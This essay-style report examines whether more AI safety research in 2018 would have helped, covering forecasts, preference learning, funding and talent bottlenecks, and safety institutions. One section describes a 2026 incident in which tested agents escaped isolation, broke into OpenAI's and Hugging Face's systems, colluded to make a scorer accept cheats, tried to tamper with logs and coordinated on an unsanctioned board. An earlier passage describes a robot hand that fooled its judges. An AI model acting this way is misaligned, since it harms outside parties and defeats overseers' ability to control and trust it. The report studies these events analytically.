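By 2026 several abilities had arrived earlier than experts expected. Grace and colleagues found that researchers surveyed in 2016 gave 20 of 32 milestones at least an even chance of being reached within ten years. One was writing a high-school essay, which they expected around 2026, but pupils were handing in essays by ChatGPT before the end of 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) lists the same survey's median estimates for an even chance of human-level performance, which were 7 years for translation and 10 for transcribing speech. Software had come close to both by 2023, at least for widely spoken languages. These medians come from only 26 and 17 people, respectively.

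The sceptics' examples have held up less well than the survey. In 2018 Brooks described a program that could label a photograph of children playing frisbee but could not say how big a frisbee was, or whether a six-month-old could play. Ordinary chatbots now answer such questions. In 2014 he wrote that AI might, with spectacular luck, have "the intentionality of a lizard" within 30 years. He did much better on self-driving cars, rejecting the many predictions that they would replace human drivers by 2018, 2019 or 2020.

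Hindsight is a limited test here. Etzioni's 25-year period does not end until 2041, and faster progress on essays and speech does not prove that AGI is near. One outcome can't show whether a forecaster who gave rapid progress a 10 per cent chance was wrong or unlucky. Ng still called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped" in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. Nobody can observe what another hundred researchers would have discovered in 2018, so the best substitute is to trace what came of the research people did do.

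### Learning from human preferences

In June 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method, described earlier, in which people compare short clips of a program's behaviour. A second program gives each clip a score r and predicts the chance that a person will prefer clip A to clip B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person will choose A is 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices, and the main program then learns to earn high scores. The researchers used about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip.

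The formula works for any A and B, including two answers to a question. In 2019 OpenAI researchers began using the method on language models. In 2022 the company reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger, and that November it released ChatGPT.

So this early work kept its value when the leading systems changed from game-playing programs to language models, which was unlikely according to the case for waiting. The work also took more than five years, with each stage building on the last, which supports Ord's tentative point about research that must happen in sequence. More researchers in 2018 might have finished it sooner, but they might equally have brought commercial chatbots forward, leaving less time to study the chatbots' dangers.

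The 2017 work also exposed a weakness. OpenAI's announcement showed a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that the people judging it thought it had succeeded. Extra effort in 2018 would probably have done more good if spent on how to supervise a system that can fool its judges than on making the basic method work sooner.

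### A search for new foundations

In 2017 MIRI began looking for a basis for AI other than neural networks, one that people could understand and direct more easily. In December 2020 its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed". He wasn't sure whether the cause was MIRI's approach, the difficulty of the subject or a fault in the theory.

MIRI accounted for more than a fifth of the narrow field's estimated spending in 2018, although some of that paid for other work. Doubling the budget for this project would probably have achieved little. The project is a clear example of the waste Ord feared, and the reason is close to the one Brooks gave, that nobody could tell which design would succeed. The leading models of 2026 still use the established design, deep neural networks trained by backpropagation, so researchers who had studied the ordinary systems of 2018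 were working on the right kind of machine.

### Systems that exploit flawed goals

The boat-racing program that crashed in circles for points was one of many that met their stated goal in a way their designers didn't intend. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, published a list of such cases in April 2018. One program, built to avoid losing at Tetris, paused the game just before losing and left it paused.

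In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using isolated computing environments meant to keep them off the internet. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the models bypassed these controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked together for days to make the scoring program accept their cheats. They also tried to tamper with logs, and about 1,200 agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board.

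Like the Tetris program, the agents of 2026 pursued the score at the expense of the task. The Tetris program could only press buttons in a game, but the agents could divide up the work and attack another company's computers. The early researchers had identified the right problem, but researchers still had no reliable remedy in 2026.

It is less clear that more research in 2018 would have prevented the attack, because OpenAI failed to use what it already had. CyberScoop reports that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in May, more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI (2026) says the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. The company was running its tests without those safeguards, as Uber was running its tests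 without a useful precaution at the time of its crash.

Other evidence points to missing knowledge. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, and it plans to change how it trains models as well as strengthen the barriers around them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, wants independent investigations to answer, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Early work on tracing a model's behaviour back to its training would have helped here, if anyone could have done it on the small models of 2018. But spending on the narrow field grew about twentyfold between 2018 and 2025 without producing a dependable answer, so doubling it in 2018 would probably not have produced one.

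The outside evidence is also limited. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at the period from 7 to 13 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at the company, which is little time to examine the behaviour of more than a thousand agents.

The incident is a fair test of Brooks's prediction that lesser trouble would come first and that people would adapt. He was right about the order, since a nasty system arrived before any superintelligence, but adapting proved harder. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. OpenAI planned closer monitoring and better isolation only after its agents had broken into another company's systems.

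## Working out what would have closed the gap

Someone who rejected the case for waiting in 2018 still had to decide what to pay for. A grant produces research only if a suitable person wants the job, an institution can employ them, and someone experienced has time to guide them. The scarcest of these three limited how fast the research effort could grow.

### What held the field back

From the outside, money looked scarce. The Future of Life Institute wrote that "limited funding and too few researchers" forced trade-offs in safety research. Its 2018 grant round could fund only a small fraction of what applicants requested.

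People who ran the organisations, however, said they were shorter of talent than of money. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) reports a survey of 37 people, most of them questioned that June. On a scale up to 4, they rated their organisations' shortage of talent at 2.8 and of money at 1.5. The sample included staff of MIRI, FHI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, OpenAI and DeepMind, but also people from animal and poverty charities, and many answered quickly. Bank balances also suggest that money was the lesser problem. At the end of 2018, the Center for Human-Compatible AI had enough for roughly two years' expenses, counting promised grants, and MIRI had enough for about a year and a half.

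Organisations that reported a shortage of "talent" were still turning away applicants who looked well qualified. Most had fewer than 30 staff, and each new hire took up the time of the few people who could train them. When asked what their own organisations would need over the next five years, 20 respondents chose operations staff, 20 chose managers and 19 chose generalist researchers, while only 11 chose experts in machine learning. In April 2019, 80,000 Hours added a warning that its talk of "talent gaps" had confused people, and that naming the particular skills in short supply was more useful.

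A fellowship for doctoral students gives a clearer test, because its costs are public. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018) says that the seven students came from more than 180 applicants. Each cost about $36,000 a year, so paying for all 180 would have cost

180 × $36,000 ≈ $6.5 million a year.

Open Philanthropy gave away well over $100 million in 2018, so it could have funded many more than seven applicants. It either doubted that the others were good enough or could not tell whether they were. The forum post *How to turn money into AI safety?* lists shortages of training, vetting, research programmes and research groups among the possible reasons donors' money went unspent. Its author thought talented people were not the main shortage.

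The field was short of lead researchers. In *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, Farquhar wrote in February 2017 that it needed more of them inside mainstream AI to work on the problems described in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. He warned that overall spending would grow less if the new university centres hired slowly, and thought that people trained on the Future of Life Institute's first grants might become available to join them. He also saw a possible "funding cliff" in 2018, when several grants would end, but new grants arrived in time. Even so, the prospect of losing funding can drive researchers away, because someone whose contract ends next year has to start looking for another job this year.

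University rules made posts harder to create. Oxford required FHI to have the money for a researcher's whole contract before hiring. A three-year post at £70,000 a year therefore needed £210,000 upfront, three times what a company would need to start paying the same person.

Training was slow too. *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* describes the usual route as a first degree, a master's in machine learning and then a doctorate. A student who began a five-year doctorate in autumn 2018 would have finished in 2023. Selection at each stage also excludes people who fall just short, such as the 53rd-best applicant for 50 places, and taking a less prestigious place at one stage makes the next harder to reach. Policy research had no agreed route, and Farquhar suggested setting up a master's or doctoral course.

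Access to company systems mattered little for technical research in 2018. Google let anyone download BERT, and many safety experiments used games that ran on an ordinary computer. Access was a bigger problem for researchers who studied products. The makers of COMPAS kept its workings secret, and outsiders learned how Uber's car had classified Elaine Herzberg only because federal investigators obtained the data.

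### A plan starting from 50 researchers

Take the rough figures for 2018 of 50 safety researchers in the narrow sense and 10,000 capability researchers, and Farquhar's cost of $300,000 for each researcher. Reaching N safety researchers adds

(N − 50) × $300,000

to yearly spending. If the number grows at a yearly rate g, it takes

ln(N / 50) / ln(1 + g)

years to get there. The table uses three rates. In the fastest, the field doubles every year. The middle rate, 43 per cent, would take 50 researchers in 2018 to the 600 technical researchers counted in 2025. The slowest, 21 per cent, is the long-run rate fitted in the 2025 count.

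| Target | Safety to capability | Extra cost a year | Years if doubling | Years at 43% | Years at 21% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 to 100 | $15 million | 1 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 1 to 10 | $285 million | 4.3 | 8.4 | 15.7 |
| 5,000 | 1 to 2 | $1.5 billion | 6.6 | 12.9 | 24.2 |

One large donor could have paid for the first target. The second would probably have cost more than Open Philanthropy gave to all its causes together, so governments or companies would have had to fund it. The third target, for safety to make up one-third of the combined field, would have cost more than the $1.1 billion the US government spent on unclassified AI research in 2015. Bengio and colleagues later proposed that one-third share for risk research in the broad sense, so it is a very demanding goal for the narrow field.

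An error in the size of the capability field affects only the third target, not the targets of 100 and 1,000 people. If there were 1,000 capability researchers, a third of the combined field would be 500 people. Reaching that would add $135 million a year and take 3.3 years with annual doubling, or 12 years at 21 per cent annual growth. If there were 100,000, the target would be 50,000 people, which would add $15 billion a year and take ten years with annual doubling, or 36 years at 21 per cent.

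The plan also assumes that all the recruits are new to AI. If they came from capability research, each move would shrink that group as well as enlarge the safety group. The two groups together have 10,050 people, and a third of that is 3,350, so 3,300 moves would be enough. At the same cost per person, the cost of safety work would fall to $990 million, most of which employers already pay for capability research. But employers would probably raise salaries to avoid losing a third of their researchers, and the $300,000 figure would soon be too low.

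Nor would the capability field have stood still. Suppose it grew by 30 per cent a year, at the low end of the estimate quoted earlier. A safety field that doubled every year would need

ln(100) / ln(2 / 1.3) ≈ 10.7 years

to reach half its size. By then there would be about 83,000 safety researchers costing $25 billion a year. At 21 per cent growth the safety field would never get there, because it would be falling further behind all the time.

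The actual outcome was close to the middle of the table. The narrow field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents by 2025, though nearly half of them worked on policy and advocacy. A donor who set a target of 1,000 people in 2018 might have considered it met. But by the same growth estimate, there were 63,000 to 105,000 capability researchers in 2025, or 57 to 95 for every person in the narrow field. The plan's goal was 10.

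### How fast supervisors could have trained others

None of these growth rates accounts for the supervision newcomers need. Suppose 10 of the 50 researchers could supervise, each could take on two new people a year, half the newcomers could supervise others from their sixth year, and nobody left. These numbers are invented but not extreme.

The field then gains 20 people a year for five years and reaches 150. In the sixth year the first newcomers start to supervise, and growth speeds up.

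| End of year | With 10 supervisors at the start | With 20 supervisors at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 260 |
| 7 | 250 | 460 |
| 10 | 550 | 1,060 |
| 13 | 1,230 | – |

In this model, doubling in the first year is impossible because each supervisor would have to take five newcomers instead of two. The second column adds ten experienced researchers from other parts of machine learning at the start, and the field reaches 1,000 researchers three years sooner. Even at $1 million each, the ten would cost $10 million a year, which is less than the plan's first step. Few other uses of $10 million in 2018 could have saved three years.

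The real field grew faster than either column, with about 600 technical researchers after seven years. Experienced people probably moved in from elsewhere, especially to company laboratories, and some newcomers learned with little supervision. The model also doesn't measure quality, so a supervisor who takes on five students instead of two raises the count even if each student learns less.

### The institutions of 2018

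Governments, universities and donors were founding or proposing institutions that eased some of these limits, though few had the narrow field in mind.

| Institution | Founder | Early budget | Main limit it addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley (2016) | Stuart Russell | $5.6 million over five years from Open Philanthropy | Supervisors |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown (2019) | Jason Matheny | $55 million over five years | Posts in policy research |
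| Fairness in AI grants (2019) | US National Science Foundation and Amazon | $20 million over three years | Money |
| Two conferences on ethics and fairness (2018) | Academics and scientific societies | Fees and sponsorship | Places to publish |
| Assuring Autonomy International Programme, York (2018) | Lloyd's Register Foundation and the University of York | £12 million over five years | Money and real machines to study |
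| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, London (2018) | British government | £9 million | Advice to government |
| International Panel on AI (proposed 2018) | Canada and France | C$15 million over five years for a centre in Montreal | Agreement on the evidence |

Russell's centre studied how to build machines that learn what people want and stay open to correction. In 2025 it had about 10 full-time equivalents, according to the count of the field, roughly the same as in 2018. That headcount understates what the centre did, because one of Russell's students, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, now leads a group at MIT that had 10 people in the same count. A centre that stays small can still relieve a shortage of supervisors if its students go on to start their own groups.

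Money alone does not keep a centre open. FHI received $13.4 million from Open Philanthropy in 2018, but two years later Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring or raising funds, and it closed in April 2024.

CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown, studies AI and national security. *Timeline of AI safety* records that it started in 2019 with $55 million. That came to $11 million a year, about two-thirds of what the whole narrow field spent in 2018. CSET continued after its first grant ended, and its data project, ETO, produces the widest count of safety papers.

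The fairness grants, awarded in three rounds from 2020, paid university researchers to find and reduce unfairness in AI systems. Amazon contributed up to half the money but had no part in choosing the winners. It was selling face-analysis software that fairness researchers had criticised, so the arrangement worried people who wanted the research to be independent. The programme ended as planned, and researchers had to apply separately for later public grants, such as those from the National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems. Three-year programmes are of limited use to a university that has to promise someone a job for a decade.

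The two conferences first met in February 2018. One, now called FAccT, grew out of workshops on fairness, accountability and transparency. The other covers AI, ethics and society. Both still meet, and they cost little compared with any research programme. They let young researchers on algorithmic bias build a publication record without persuading a general AI conference that the subject belonged there. By 2025 the general conferences were also accepting plenty of this work, and finding a place to publish was no longer a serious obstacle.

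### Robot assurance at York

The York programme matters here because few of the counts include robots. According to Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *AAIP Programme Overview* (2018), Lloyd's Register Foundation provided £10 million and the university about £2 million for management and leadership. The overview contrasts the safety of autonomous systems with "the traditional focus on failure" and raises the question of what criteria regulators should use to accept such systems. Both points applied to the Uber crash, which happened two months after the programme began.

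Its founders knew that one university could not supply enough people. They planned for other organisations to do much of the work, partly because the problems cross borders, as ships do. In July 2018, University of York's *Up to £500,000 awards available for demonstrator projects* (2018) announced that the programme would fund up to ten projects, with up to £500,000 for each. Ten full awards would have used £5 million, more than two-fifths of the budget.

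The programme had paid for 26 of these demonstrator projects by its end in 2023, according to the University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*. At £500,000 each they would have cost £13 million, more than the whole programme, so the average award must have been smaller. The university also credits its own programme with influencing regulation and improving practice in several industries, but showing which rules changed because of the research would take a case-by-case study.

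York's work continued after its original funding ran out because Lloyd's Register Foundation backed a successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy. The foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* describes this as a £10 million partnership. The centre's director, John McDermid, helped review the British government's 2023 paper on the risks of the most advanced AI. York also won one of the publicly funded doctoral training centres in AI. It specialises in safe and trustworthy AI, while others cover subjects such as healthcare and farming, according to the foundation's *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of Safe AI experts*. A programme that began by paying for projects went on to train people, which takes longer but helps with a shortage that limited research more than the lack of project money did.

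### Advisers and an international panel

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was supposed to tell ministers where rules on data and AI fell short. It could point out gaps in research or regulation but had no power to fill them, and it never received the independent legal status the government had first intended. In 2020 it published a long review of bias in automated decisions. Ministers let its advisory board lapse in 2023 and renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in 2024.

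Canada and France announced their panel in December 2018, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate science for governments. The United States resisted at first. The plan became the Global Partnership on AI, which began in June 2020 with 15 members and ran working groups on subjects such as responsible AI and the future of work. In 2024 its members merged it with the OECD's AI work. It never became an authoritative source of scientific assessment like the climate panel.

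One reason may be that the comparison came too early. The climate panel had decades of measurements to summarise when it began in 1988. A panel on AGI risk in 2018 would have found nine journal articles, mostly philosophical. A panel would have had much more to say about unfair decisions or factory robots.

A later attempt, the *International AI Safety Report*, got further. Britain commissioned it after the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risks. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and about 30 countries named advisers. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report gives officials a common starting point, which they lacked in 2018. It does not fund new research, so it cannot settle questions that nobody has studied.

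### Institutes, fellowships and company teams

The largest change since 2018 is that governments now employ safety researchers directly. Britain set up an AI safety institute in 2023, and the United States followed with a smaller one, which it renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The British institute can offer secure jobs and large computing budgets, and it tests leading models before release, which no public body did in 2018.

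Its funding is still growing. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports another £120 million in October 2026, nearly twice its earlier budget of £66 million a year. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) puts Britain's whole AI security package at more than £415 million, although much of that is for cyber-defence and biological threats and would not count as safety research in the narrow sense. That total would have been hard to believe in 2018, and money is no longer the tightest limit, at least for governments.

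Fellowships have eased the shortage of trained people, but unevenly. Open Philanthropy's scheme for doctoral students grew to ten places in 2020, when more than 380 people applied, according to its *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2020). The next year it chose only four of 397 applicants, or 1 per cent. The five classes from 2018 to 2022 supported 40 students for about $8.7 million. That was cheap, but 40 people in five years were too few for a field meant to grow by hundreds, and the funding did not commit anyone to working on safety. For example, Noam Brown, one of the first seven fellows, had already built a program that beat top poker players, and he later helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models.

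Shorter programmes now train more people. MATS Research, which pairs newcomers with established researchers for about three months, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that employers relied heavily on such programmes because they trusted the word of a colleague who had worked with the candidate more than interviews or even publications. Some interviewees thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them test four or five times as many people, though the research would suffer.

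Company safety teams remove a different obstacle by paying well and giving researchers the newest models and enough computing power to experiment on them. But they also compete with universities for the people who could train others. A professor who moves to a company may do better research there but stop training doctoral students, a loss that doesn't show up in counts of safety staff.

### Limits that remain in 2026

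Seven years after 80,000 Hours' survey, employers told MATS Research much the same thing, that plenty of talented junior people want to enter the field but there are too few senior people to guide them, even where money is available. Organisations therefore hire only those who need little help, which leaves juniors with nowhere to learn. Automation may make this worse. Beginners tend to accept bad AI-written code that experienced engineers can spot, and employers expect to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. This evidence is impressions from 23 interviews, and MATS Research has an interest in the finding because it runs a mentoring programme and asks for donations. But the 2018 survey and Farquhar's warning came from other people and suggest the same problem.

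Access has become a much bigger problem than it was in 2018. MATS Research reports that building safety measures into products cannot be studied outside the leading companies. An engineer there has to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions, and companies usually give such jobs to engineers who already know their systems. A university researcher can invent a safety method but cannot test whether it works in a product with millions of users.

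Outsiders can study fairly advanced abilities without asking permission by using models that anyone can download. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 that lag had been six to ten months. But outsiders still cannot see how a company trained its own model, which is what METR wanted investigators to examine after the attack on Hugging Face.

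A lack of independence is the hardest limit to remove with money. The British institute is part of a government department, and it has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, whose models it has reason to test. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder. The institute learns a good deal from companies' cooperation, and a company that disliked its findings could cooperate less, so legal rights of access would protect it better than a bigger budget.

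Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will face the same difficulty. Its scientists may have to judge whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models help people make dangerous pathogens, while relying on computing that those companies supply. The government has promised the lab £100 million. The two companies will add up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*, though credits cost a company less to provide than their listed price.

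Another British plan addresses the problem more directly. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents where AI agents go out of control. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI chose which week its outside investigators would look at. A public unit could decide for itself what period to examine, as long as the law requires companies to hand over their logs.
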